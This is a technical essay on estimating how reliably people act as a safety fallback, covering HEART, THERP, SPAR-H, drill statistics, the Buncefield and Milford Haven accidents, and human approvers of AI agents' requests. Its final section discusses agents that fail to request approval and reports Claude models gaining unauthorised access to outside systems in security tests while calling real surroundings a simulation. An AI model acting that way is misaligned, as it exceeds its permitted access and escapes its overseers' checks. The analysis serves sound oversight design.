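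The choice of generic task matters far more. An analyst who treats the response as a rapid, routine action would start from task E and get 0.26. One who takes "respond correctly to system commands" to mean answering an alarm would start from task H and get 0.00026, a thousand times lower. Task H assumes a system that interprets the plant's state accurately, which an ordinary level alarm does not do, so an assessor should challenge the choice of task H in almost any claim for a human fallback. An analyst can also count a condition twice. Task D already includes haste, so adding the full effect of a time shortage makes the estimate too high.

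The person who approves an AI agent's requests, and answers 50 a day, probably fits task D best. With 12.5 harmful requests a year and an error probability of 0.09, that person would approve about one harmful request a year before the analyst adds any error-producing conditions.

Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the conditions against later research. They reviewed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error counts, at least ten participants per condition and participants similar to the working population. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including ×17 for unfamiliarity and ×11 for time shortage. Because they also kept conditions for which they found no new evidence, this is weaker support than the number kept suggests. Williams was checking his own method, and his company shared the cost with HSE.

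Several of the changes raise the estimated chance that a called operator fails. Bell and Williams raised the multiplier for high emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 and the one for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. They also added distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day, with a multiplier of up to 2.4 between the best hour, around 16:00, and the worst, around 03:00. If the tank's alarm sounds at 03:00 while another job half distracts the operator, the two new conditions multiply the estimate by 2.4 and 2.5, raising it from 0.04 to 0.23.

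Multiplying the effects of several strong conditions can also produce a probability above 1. Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of label design*, asked eight experienced nurses to apply HEART to giving an intravenous drug in a simulated intensive care unit for newborns. The nurses chose task G and four conditions: time shortage, lack of independent checks, distraction and confusing labels. The result was 1.33, which analysts have to treat as certain failure. Representing the same label problem by a different condition on the list gave 0.57. The study used a later nominal value of 0.002 for task G. With the original 0.0004, the first result would have been 0.27.

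The absolute figures are not believable, because nobody could run a ward on which nurses fail this often. The comparison between labels is more useful. Replacing look-alike labels with clearer ones reduced the estimate by 62% under the first condition and 44% under the second. In an earlier simulation that Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues cite, redesigned labels reduced wrong selections from 63% to 40%, a similar improvement. HEART is better for finding which change to an alarm or procedure would help most than for supplying a number for a safety claim.

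HSE's warning that HEART "requires expert application" is justified because the result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. A reviewer should expect the record to show the version of the tables, the generic task, every proportion and the reasons for each, and should recalculate the result with slightly different choices.

### What THERP and SPAR-H add

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which comes from nuclear power, divides a task into steps, whereas HEART treats it as a whole. THERP's handbook gives error probabilities for each kind of step. Bridges and Clark reproduce its values for leaving out a step. With a checklist of up to ten items that people tick off correctly, the probability is 0.001 per item. Without ticking off, it is 0.003, or 0.01 for a longer list. If people should use the written procedure but don't, it is 0.05. All these values assume good conditions.

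In THERP, the chance of a correct diagnosis also depends on the time available. According to Bridges and colleagues, a control-room operator in a nuclear plant has a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with at least 10 minutes and a 99% chance with 40. Suppose the tank's procedure has four steps and no tick boxes. The probability of leaving out a step is then about 4 × 0.003 = 0.012. With 10 minutes for diagnosis, the total probability of failure is about 0.11, nine-tenths of it from diagnosis errors. With 40 minutes, the total is about 0.02. Giving the operator more time would therefore help much more than a better checklist. However, the time curve assumes no other alarms, and a nuclear control room has several operators who can respond, while a fuel terminal may have one.

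THERP also has formulas for how one failure makes the next more likely, which matter when two people are supposed to back each other up.

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H) is quicker. It multiplies a base probability, 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, by ratings for a fixed set of factors such as time, stress, training and procedures. A reviewer can easily retrace the calculation, but not always the reasons for the ratings.

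Bridges and colleagues have adapted SPAR-H for process plants. They start from a lowest error probability of 0.0008 and multiply it by a factor for practice, which is about (250 ÷ practices per year)^0.6 for rare alarms. Real alarms and drills both count as practice. The factor is 27 for an operator who practises the response once a year, which gives an error probability of 0.022, and 109 for one who practises it once in ten years, which gives 0.087.

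The other ratings in the same table are less encouraging. "Slight fatigue" doubles the error probability, and procedures that are no more than 75% accurate multiply it by 20. Bridges and colleagues mark both as normal for the process industry. Under these conditions, an operator with one practice a year would fail with a probability of 0.022 × 2 × 20 = 0.88. By this method, a typical plant could claim no credit for its operators until it had improved its procedures. That may be true, but all three authors work for a consulting firm that helps plants make such improvements, and they describe the method as partly based on the firm's unpublished data.

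### How accurate the methods are

Kirwan, Kennedy and Taylor-Adams published the main validation of HEART, THERP and a third method, JHEDI, in 1997. Thirty assessors each used one method to estimate error probabilities for tasks whose real error rates the researchers knew. According to a summary by Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues, the estimates as a whole correlated significantly with the real values, as did those of 23 individual assessors. "Precision", the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the real value, ranged from 60% to 87% and averaged 72%.

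If the estimate for the tank's operator is 0.04, a factor of ten either way covers everything from 0.004 to 0.4, and more than a quarter of estimates were off by more than that. Estimates this rough can separate easy tasks from very hard ones, but they can't show that a person fails less than one time in ten.

Two later studies, both supported by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compared predictions with the performance of nuclear operators in simulators. In the first, which NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* summarises, 14 licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. They faced two kinds of accident, a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, each in a simple and a complex version. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 possible failures. The crews did not know the scenarios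 in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

For the water supply accidents, predictions for the same failure differed by a factor of about 10, even after the researchers removed the highest and lowest values. For the burst tube, they differed by a factor of about 100 on average. Many teams underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest tasks. One predicted a failure probability of 0.025 for a task at which every crew failed. That team had assumed the crews would have nothing left to diagnose once they had started the right emergency procedure, but the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's state as they followed the steps.

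No method's estimates were consistently cautious, so a company cannot choose one as a safe upper estimate in a safety claim. Methods that gave a detailed account of how the crew might fail often described the real problems well, but their numbers were no closer to the observed failure rates.

The first study could not separate the method from the people using it, because only one team used each method, with one exception. The second study, reported by Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, corrected this by having two teams use each of four methods. A ninth team used a hybrid, and all the teams made predictions for a US plant's training simulator. For most tasks, the predictions of two teams using the same method differed by a factor of about ten or less. Liao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to decisions that the methods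 leave to the analyst, such as which steps to include in the timing and whether to give credit for correcting an error.

The predictions were somewhat more consistent than in the first study. The teams had visited the plant and interviewed its trainers, and some had learned from the earlier results. The reference data were limited because only four crews took part. All four failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two. Nearly all teams identified the hard tasks, but their estimated error probabilities for the easiest task still varied widely. Liao and colleagues suspect that the field has not agreed on how often people fail under good conditions. Any claim that a human fallback has a low error probability depends on that rate. The full results are in Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*.

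The NRC and the US electricity industry's research institute responded by developing IDHEAS, the Integrated Decision-tree Human Event Analysis System. It combines a detailed analysis of how a crew could fail with a more structured way of estimating the probability of failure, so that different analysts should get similar results. Its later general version separates failures in detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. These correspond closely to the person's links in the tank's chain.

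### How many drills a claim needs

A company can also test its operators. If a person failed one time in ten, the chance of 29 successful drills in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. After 29 drills without a failure, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error probability in those drills is below 0.1. Twenty-eight drills are not enough, because the chance would be 5.2%. Claiming a lower error probability takes many more drills, as does making the same claim after a failure.

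| Claimed error probability | Drills needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A terminal with ten operators who each do one drill a year on the tank's alarm would need three years to support a failure probability of 0.1 and thirty to support 0.01. These figures are also valid only if the company fixes the number of drills beforehand and counts all of them. If it starts again after each failure, it will eventually get the 29 successes in a row needed for 0.1, whatever the real failure rate.

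Even a group with a real error probability of 0.05, half the claimed value, has only a 23% chance of completing 29 drills without a failure. One failure in 29 drills is therefore no reason to reject a claim of 0.1, but the company has to continue to 46 drills.

Smaller samples provide very little information about how often people fail. In the Halden study, none of 14 crews failed at one action, which put its error probability between 0.0001 and 0.13 with 90% confidence. Two predictions that differed by a factor of a thousand could both be consistent with that result.

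Bridges and colleagues describe a quick way of doing such drills, which three chemical companies tried in the USA, Canada and Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer hands a randomly chosen operator an index card that names an alarm and the time available, then records how long the operator takes to carry out the response. The operator passes by taking the right action within the limit. Each drill took less than 15 minutes, including the paperwork, and operators had little warning. The companies ran 98 drills on 12 alarms. Nobody failed, and the average response took between 2 and 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

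If all 98 drills measured the same failure probability, that probability is below 0.03 with 95% confidence. Pooling them is generous, because the drills came from different plants, operators and alarms. No single alarm had more than 12 drills, and several had only five, which would be consistent with a failure rate of 45%. Of the three companies, only the Malaysian one, with 60 drills, had enough to support a failure probability of 0.1 by itself.

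Bridges and Clark give the example of a unit with 20 operators and 130 alarms, where drilling every operator on every alarm means 2,600 combinations and about 430 hours of drills a year. They suggest drilling a random sample of 131 combinations, about an hour per operator, and rejecting the claim for all 2,600 if eight or more drills fail. Seven failures in 131 do support an average failure rate below 0.1. But if one of the 130 alarms gave nobody enough time to reach the valve, the sample would contain about one drill on that alarm, or none, and the whole unit would pass.

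Bridges and Clark's alternative is to sort the alarms into ten groups of 13 similar ones and sample 91 combinations from each, with a limit of five failures per group. The impossible alarm would then cause about seven failures in its group. This takes 910 drills a year, so the company has to decide between measuring its operators' average reliability and checking that each alarm works. A safety claim for one tank requires checking that tank's alarm.

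### Why expected drills flatter the operator

A drill that starts by handing the operator an index card doesn't test whether they would notice the alarm, as Bridges and colleagues acknowledge of their own drills. The operator also knows which alarm it is, has no other alarms to deal with and doesn't wonder whether it is false. Nobody really stops a ship during a drill, so the operator has no reason to hesitate over the cost. Drills are also rarely held at 03:00, because a supervisor has to be free.

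Bridges and colleagues propose doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event. This has no effect if the observed rate is zero, so the company should double the upper limit instead. For the 98 drills, that gives about 0.06. If operators also failed to notice one real alarm in 20, a made-up figure, the total would be about 0.11. Even the pooled results, which looked like strong evidence for an error probability well below 0.1, would then no longer support a probability that low.

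Drills are more convincing when the operator doesn't expect them and has to notice the alarm. A technician can trigger the real alarm with a test signal, at night and during busy transfers as well as on quiet afternoons, while a second person stands ready to stop the test. Records of real alarms are even better if the company counts late and wrong responses as failures, along with missed alarms, but they accumulate slowly. At 0.1 demands a year, the tank's alarm would take 290 years to produce 29 records.

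The approver of an AI agent's requests is easier to test. The company can hide harmful test requests among the real ones and block their effects if the approver accepts them. One test a week would be enough to support a failure probability of 0.1 within seven months if the approver catches every one. The tests must resemble the mistakes the agent makes, because an approver who rejects a command to delete everything may still accept a plausible one that names the wrong database.

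### Whether a person has an error rate

Some engineers object to estimating a failure probability for a person at all. They argue that a relay's failures come from the relay itself, so a company can measure its failure rate in one plant and use it in another. A person's errors depend on the task, the display, the time available and what else is going on, so on this view "the operator's failure probability" is not meaningful.

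The Halden study supports the premise. In the simple version of the burst tube accident, all 14 crews identified the damaged steam generator and isolated it. In the complex version, the radiation indicators that normally reveal the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task. The failure rate rose from 0 to 50% although the crews, their training and the required action were the same.

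Design can have a large effect too. Bridges and Clark calculate an error probability of 0.047 for an operator who receives an alarm about a hot tank of chemicals and has to ask a colleague in the field to turn on a water spray. With the same training, the calculated probability falls to 0.005 if the operator can turn on the spray from the control room and watch it on a video screen.

One reply is that hardware also depends on its conditions. The PFD of a sensor changes with how often technicians test it, and a valve in dirty service sticks more often than one in clean service. Engineers therefore state the conditions along with the figure. HRA methods such as HEART and THERP do the same, assigning values to tasks and circumstances rather than to individuals. This answers the objection in principle, but human performance is much more sensitive to conditions than hardware is. The failure of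 one instrument can make a reliable operator ineffective, but it rarely has that effect on another sensor.

The failure probability claimed for the operator has to cover the conditions in which demands occur, including the bad ones. Suppose the operator fails two times in 100 when the instruments work and half the time when a faulty gauge contradicts the alarm, and that one demand in ten involves such a gauge. The overall probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. Drills with working instruments would give an estimate of 0.02, less than a third of that. Nearly three-quarters of the failures involve a faulty gauge, so the company would gain more by making the fault obvious than by adding drills.

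Unlike a stuck relay, a person who fails can notice that something is still wrong and try again. In the complex version of the water supply accident, 7 of the 10 crews in the analysis did not start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but all seven started it in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. Many analysts had overestimated the chance that a crew that failed the first time would fail again.

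This recovery is possible only if the operator has time left and gets new information from the plant, and an assessor can check both. The tank's operator, with 5 minutes to spare and a gauge reading that keeps rising, might correct a wrong first action, but someone who approves an irreversible deletion cannot. An assessor should give the two different error probabilities, even if they make the first mistake equally often.

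## Independence, workload and rare alarms

An operator who passes nine drills out of ten can still fail in every real emergency where the initiating fault also disabled the alarm. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs), which is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the event that starts the accident. Operators usually know only what their instruments show them about a closed tank, so an assessor should check the independence of the instruments before estimating the operator's reliability.

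### What an alarm may share

Under clause 8.2.1 of the guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, a company can count an alarm as reducing demands on the automatic trip only if the alarm's sensor is not part of the trip. The sensor also must not control the process if a loss of control would create a demand.

If the alarm shares a sensor with the trip, both layers fail together more often than multiplying their PFDs would predict. For example, the alarm, operator and valve together might have a PFD of 0.075 and the trip a PFD of 0.015, with the level sensor contributing 0.01 to each. With separate sensors, both layers fail in about 0.0011 of demands. With a shared sensor, both fail whenever it does, so the figure rises to about 0.010, roughly nine times as high, even though neither layer's own PFD has changed.

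Separate sensors can still fail for the same reason. Clause 9.5 warns that buying them from different manufacturers may achieve little if they connect to the process in the same way. The same deposits could then block both connections.

HSE's specialists look for similar problems with the operator. Chambers was in the group that assessed all the LOPA studies from British fuel storage sites after the Buncefield fire. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, lists three situations in which HSE would not accept credit for the operator:

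- The operator acts through a valve or other final element that belongs to another layer. If the valve jams, both layers fail.
- The operator relies on the control system's sensor and alarm display.
- The operator has other demands on their time.

Taken literally, these rules would exclude almost every control-room operator, since nearly all have other duties and most alarms run through the control system. The worksheet Chambers published in 2020 is less strict about shared equipment and withholds credit for the alarm only where the shared gauge has failed. This is the better rule, because a shared part matters only in accidents where it fails. For competing duties, the equivalent test is whether the operator can drop the other work and still finish the response in time.

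### What the operators depended on at Buncefield

The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (HSE and Environment Agency, 2011) is the official account of why Tank 912 at Buncefield overflowed. At 03:05 on 11 December 2005, the level shown for the tank stopped rising, although petrol was still flowing in. The tank began to overflow at 05:37. By the time the vapour exploded, just after 06:00, more than 250,000 litres had escaped.

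The control room seemed to have several safeguards:

| What the supervisors depended on | Its condition that night |
|---|---|
| Level reading on the screen | The gauge had stuck |
| Three high-level alarms | All three used the stuck gauge's reading, so none could sound |
| Independent high-level switch, with its own alarm and automatic shutdown | Inoperable, because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position |
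| Emergency stop button on the screen | Never connected, and some supervisors did not know this |
| Flow rate in the pipeline | Not shown in the control room; it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge |

An analyst who had given the alarms and their operator a PFD of 0.1 and the switch a PFD of 0.01 would have calculated that one demand in 1,000 would lead to an overflow. On the night, both PFDs were 1. The supervisor's error probability made no difference to the alarm layer, because no alarm sounded.

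The only remaining defence was someone noticing that the reading had not changed for two and a half hours. The system had one screen, on which supervisors could fully view only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back, behind four others. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm if the level stayed still while a tank was filling, but the site did not have this feature.

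The high-level switch had its own sensor and passed the usual test of independence, but it was not fully independent of the gauge because the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so after a routine test they left the lever unsecured, which could disable the switch.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, or called the contractor. They did not record the failures in the defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The site had also knowingly run without a working switch at other times. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the switch on Tank 912 had failed, and the site kept using the tank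 until a new switch arrived on 1 July. Those three months alone gave the switch an average PFD of about 0.24 for the year, too high for SIL 1.

The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge and the inoperable switch each increased the site's reliance on the other. Anyone reviewing one safeguard at a time could conclude that the other would be enough.

### Why a second checker adds less than expected

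A company that doubts it can rely on one operator may add a second. After Buncefield, the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG) defined "operator cross-checks" so that a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) could take the second operator into account. Chambers summarises the requirements: the check has to be independent of the control system and the other layers, leave records that an auditor can examine, and include an action that prevents the accident. Claims for these checks often cover only noticing the hazard and omit the preventive action.

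If two people fail independently, each one time in ten, both fail one time in 100. But if the first person has failed, the second is probably facing the same difficulty, such as a misleading display. THERP allows for this with five levels of dependence, and its handbook, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), gives a formula for each. In the table, k is the second person's failure probability if the first person's failure has no effect on it. The figures are for two people who each fail with a probability of 0.1.

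| Dependence | Formula for the second person, given that the first has failed | Result for k = 0.1 | Both fail | Combined risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 69 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.0229 | 44 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 18 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

At high dependence, adding a second person cuts failures by less than half. Training that person better hardly helps. If k falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the probability that both fail only falls from 0.055 to 0.0505, because the formula puts the second person's chance of failing at one half or more once the first has failed. Reducing the dependence from high to low, without any extra training, would lower the probability that both fail to 0.0145.

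The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging how closely related the two tasks are and how close together they are in place and time. A colleague who glances at the same screen a minute later is highly dependent. At Buncefield, that colleague would have seen the same stuck reading, but a technician measuring the tank level by hand would have found the error. For equipment, IEC's guidance similarly rejects the idea that two identical systems, each with a risk reduction factor of 3,300, together give a factor of about ten million. It suggests pairing the first system with a simpler one of a different design. A second approver of an AI agent's requests adds little by reading the same summary as the first, but may add a lot by looking at the database itself.

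The percentages behind the formulas (5% dependence for low, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high) have no documented basis, and the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, tried to do this with student operators who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. They counted how often a student who failed at one step also failed at a later one. They estimated dependence at between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of steps, which suggests that THERP's "low" level may be too optimistic.

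These estimates should not replace THERP's values yet. Each comes from only one or two students who failed both steps in a pair, and the table includes no pair in which nobody did, so it could not show zero dependence. Yang and Park also assumed a basic failure rate of one in 1,000 for students who had not already made a mistake, although students failed the earlier steps in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. In one pair, five students failed the first step and one of them also failed the second, which gives a dependence of 20%. If the basic failure rate for the second step were one in five, the same result would show no dependence. The data also cover successive actions by one person, not by two people.

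For a safety claim, it is safer to assume high dependence between two people unless the second uses different information at a different place or time. The 0.01 figure for independent people needs the strongest evidence.

### Alarm floods and competing work

Operators may miss an alarm during a plant upset that they would notice in a drill. On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve had closed, but the control system showed it as open, and flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not empty. About five hours later, a pipe failed and released around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists too many alarms among the causes, along with screens that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut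 it down.

HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling* (2000) reports that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. On average, each operator had one alarm every five seconds. Nobody can read, diagnose and act on alarms at that speed, so any human error probability (HEP) for a single alarm would have been meaningless.

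*Designing issues of the alarm system in context of functional safety* (Kosmowski, 2015) gives the alarm rate benchmarks from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191. In normal operation, an operator should receive no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average. In the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than 20 alarms may be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 will probably make the operator stop using the alarm system. The alarm rate at Milford Haven was in the worst band even when divided between two people.

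IEC 62682 treats about 6 alarms an hour as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and its target is for fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods to exceed that number.

An average rate within the benchmarks can still be too high for a credited alarm. Suppose alarms arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average, and each takes three minutes to handle. There is a 30% chance that the operator is busy with another alarm when the tank's alarm sounds. With one alarm every four minutes, the chance is 75%. A flood of 20 alarms in ten minutes brings an hour's work, and the operator will answer the tank's alarm in time only if they recognise it as more urgent than the others.

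Alarm floods also tend to coincide with demands, because the same upset causes both. Suppose the operator misses the tank's alarm 5% of the time on a quiet day and half the time in a flood, and one demand in three comes during a flood. The overall failure probability is ⅔ × 0.05 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.2, so the company could not claim a risk reduction factor of 10, even if it met the IEC target by keeping floods to less than 1% of the year.

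Adding alarms can make this worse. *Final element failure alarms* (Kemble, 2022) discusses alarms that alert operators when a trip has operated but its valve has not closed. A trip typically sets off a flood of other alarms, and by the time the valve alarm sounds, much of the time to respond has gone. Kemble also warns that operators may take the absence of such an alarm as proof that the plant is safe. A company that wants credit for operators' response to this alarm should show that it stands out from the others and leaves enough time to act.

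Good design can restore much of the credit. Using SPAR-H, Kosmowski calculated an operator error probability of 0.5 with a plant's existing procedures and displays, and 0.05 after improvements to both. According to the table in the same article, a claimed PFD below 0.1 requires that the alarm be obvious to the operator and have the highest priority in the system, and that the response be simple and always the same. If a large share of a site's alarms have top priority, operators can no longer use priority to decide which alarm to handle first.

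Operators can also be overloaded without an alarm flood. Buncefield's throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s. Its supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, five in a row, and with overtime sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. They had no fixed breaks and were not paid for the handover between shifts. On the night of the fire, they were apparently confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

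### False alarms

Operators learn from experience what an alarm usually means. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave participants a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The rest tended to answer all of the alarms or none.

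The effect on a rare but important alarm could be severe. If a tank needs the operator once in ten years and its alarm sounds falsely nine times in that period, only one alarm in ten is true. An operator who behaved like most of the participants would ignore nine out of ten alarms, so the probability of failing to respond to the true one would be 0.9. Real operators have more reason to check, since ignoring a true alarm could kill people, so this example shows the direction of the effect and is not an estimate of its size.

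Evidence from air traffic control is more encouraging. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Although 45% were false, the researchers found no sign that centres with more false alerts ignored more true ones or answered them later. Controllers often acted before the alert. They could check each alert against a radar picture, whereas a tank operator with a single gauge has nothing to compare the alarm with. A second source of information therefore reveals a stuck gauge and lets the operator dismiss a false alarm without learning to dismiss true ones.

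An accurate alarm can also stop serving as a warning. The eight supervisors at Buncefield used the three alarm levels differently. They sometimes let the petrol pass the "high" alarm and, when storage was short, the "high-high" alarm as well. An alarm that sounds during ordinary filling becomes a progress marker, and its silence suggests that the tank still has room.

### Rare events

People are also worse at finding something they seldom encounter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained a tool, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

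Time on watch also affects how many rare signals people miss. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, Mackworth (1948) had observers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours.

A loud alarm spares the operator this kind of watching, which is one reason to prefer it to having someone monitor a screen. Noticing the stuck level reading at Buncefield, however, was a task like Mackworth's, and it was harder because the sign of trouble was a lack of movement.

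A person who approves an AI agent's actions has to search for harmful requests without an alarm to signal them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, harmful requests are ten times rarer than the targets in the hardest condition that Wolfe and colleagues tested. If the company hides one harmful test request a week among 250 real ones, the rate rises to about one in 200, so the tests keep the approver more alert as well as measuring performance. If the company stops the tests once it has enough results, the error rate it measured may no longer apply.

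### Skills that fade when automation works well

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work takes away the practice operators need for the rare occasions when they have to take over. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for years may have lost the skill to control it. The most successful automation, which seldom needs an operator to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

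The practice formula of Bridges and colleagues gives a failure probability of about 1 in 100 for an operator who answers four real alarms a year under good conditions, and about 9 in 100 for one who answers a single alarm in ten years. If better controls reduced the alarms from four a year to one in ten years, alarms would be 40 times rarer but the operator would be nine times more likely to fail, so accidents would be only about four times rarer. With one drill a year added, accidents would be about 18 times rarer than they were before the controls improved.

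Later tests suggest that some skills last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off for parts of the flight. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

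Pressing the button that closes the valve is probably the skill a tank operator keeps longest. The ability to work out which tank is filling, or to realise that the gauge is wrong, may fade sooner. A yearly drill in which a supervisor announces the alarm and the operator presses the button would not reveal this loss.

### Checks for an auditor

Chambers raises the difficulty of establishing whether operators remain as reliable as the analyst first estimated. Calculation cannot remove this difficulty, but an auditor can look for signs that reliability has fallen.

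| Check | Sign that the credit has lapsed |
|---|---|
| Follow the signals for control, alarm and trip from sensor to valve, on the drawings and at the tank | A shared sensor, display or valve that the LOPA counts as separate |
| Inspect the alarm and trip after technicians have finished a routine test | A lever or switch still in the test position |
| Compare the fault log with the contractor's invoices and ask supervisors about recurring faults | The same fault several times with no known cause, or repairs that nobody logged |
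| Count alarms per operator in ten-minute periods, especially during past upsets | Floods at the times when the credited alarm would sound |
| Find out what operators did the last 20 times the alarm sounded | Operators acknowledged it and carried on |
| Compare hours worked with the planned rota | Regular overtime, missed breaks or rushed handovers |
| Look up when each operator last answered the alarm or practised the response | Less practice than the error estimate assumed |

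Improvised aids are another sign that operators no longer trust their equipment. Buncefield's supervisors kept a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full, and one of them had asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. An auditor who asked the supervisors why they no longer trusted the equipment would have learned more than from reading the procedures.

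IEC 62682 also requires records that an auditor can ask for. Kemble lists the duties for highly managed alarms, such as the tank's. The company must test them periodically and document the results, including how it resolved any failures. Operators need refresher training as well as initial training. The company must also have a rule for authorising shelving, which means silencing an alarm temporarily, and keep an audit trail of it.

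If the auditor finds that a credit has lapsed, the company has to recalculate the risk without it. The trip on the tank that receives petrol by mistake once in ten years needed a risk reduction factor of only 7.5 while the alarm chain counted. Without that credit it needs a factor of 100, and a trip designed for a factor of 10 would allow an overflow every 100 years. IEC 62682 requires interim alarms or procedures when a highly managed alarm is out of service for more than one shift, unless the process is in a state in which the accident cannot happen. For the tank, that could mean measuring the level by hand during every transfer, or not filling it until the alarm works again.

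## When the AI system itself decides to call a person

A petrol tank's alarm sounds when a sensor registers a high level, whatever the control room staff expect. An AI agent often has no such sensor to trigger a request for approval. Instead, the language model that runs the agent has to judge, partway through a task, that the next step is risky enough to check with someone. This judgement is the "detect" link in the response chain. The notification, the approver and the mechanism that blocks a refused command all come after it, so they cannot help if the model never asks for approval.

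### Adding missed calls to the sum

The share of hazardous cases in which the model does not call a person (m) and the chance that the person fails after a call (h) together determine how often the whole response fails.

total failure = m + (1 − m) × h

If the model misses 20% of hazardous cases and the person fails on 10% of the rest, the safety function fails in 28% of hazardous cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28). The risk reduction factor is about 3.6, well below the 10 that the person alone would justify. The table gives the factor for other combinations.

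| Missed calls | Person fails 1 time in 10 | Person fails 1 time in 100 | Person never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 7% | 6.1 | 13 | 14 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When the model misses 20% of cases, training the approver to make a tenth as many errors raises the factor only from 3.6 to 4.8.

Missed calls are also hard to see in the company's records. The approver sees only the requests that the agent sends. If the approver receives 12.5 harmful requests a year and the agent misses 20% of hazardous actions, there are about 15.6 hazardous actions a year in total, and about three of them go ahead without a request. Hiding harmful test requests among the real ones measures the approver's error rate but not m. To estimate m, the company has to give the agent tasks that contain a hazard and count how often it goes ahead without asking.

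### How one mistake can cause the hazard and suppress the call

Suppose an agent has to delete an old test copy of a database and picks the live one by mistake. In the company's tests, the agent requested approval before 98% of deletions from live databases. But here its reasoning labels the target as a test copy that seems harmless to delete, so it might request approval only one time in ten. If half of all hazardous deletions begin with this confusion, the miss rate (the share that go ahead without a request for approval) is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.46, which is 23 times the rate in the tests.

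An analyst who lists "agent picks the wrong database" as a cause and "agent asks first" as a protection layer would multiply the probabilities of two failures as if they were independent, when both can come from the same mistake. The same problem arises when an alarm shares a sensor with the system that controls a tank's filling. The agent's mistake can also mislead the person, because the model usually writes the request, and a request to "delete the test copy" gives the approver little reason to refuse.

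Recent incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models show how strong this effect can be. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning, despite clear evidence that they were real.

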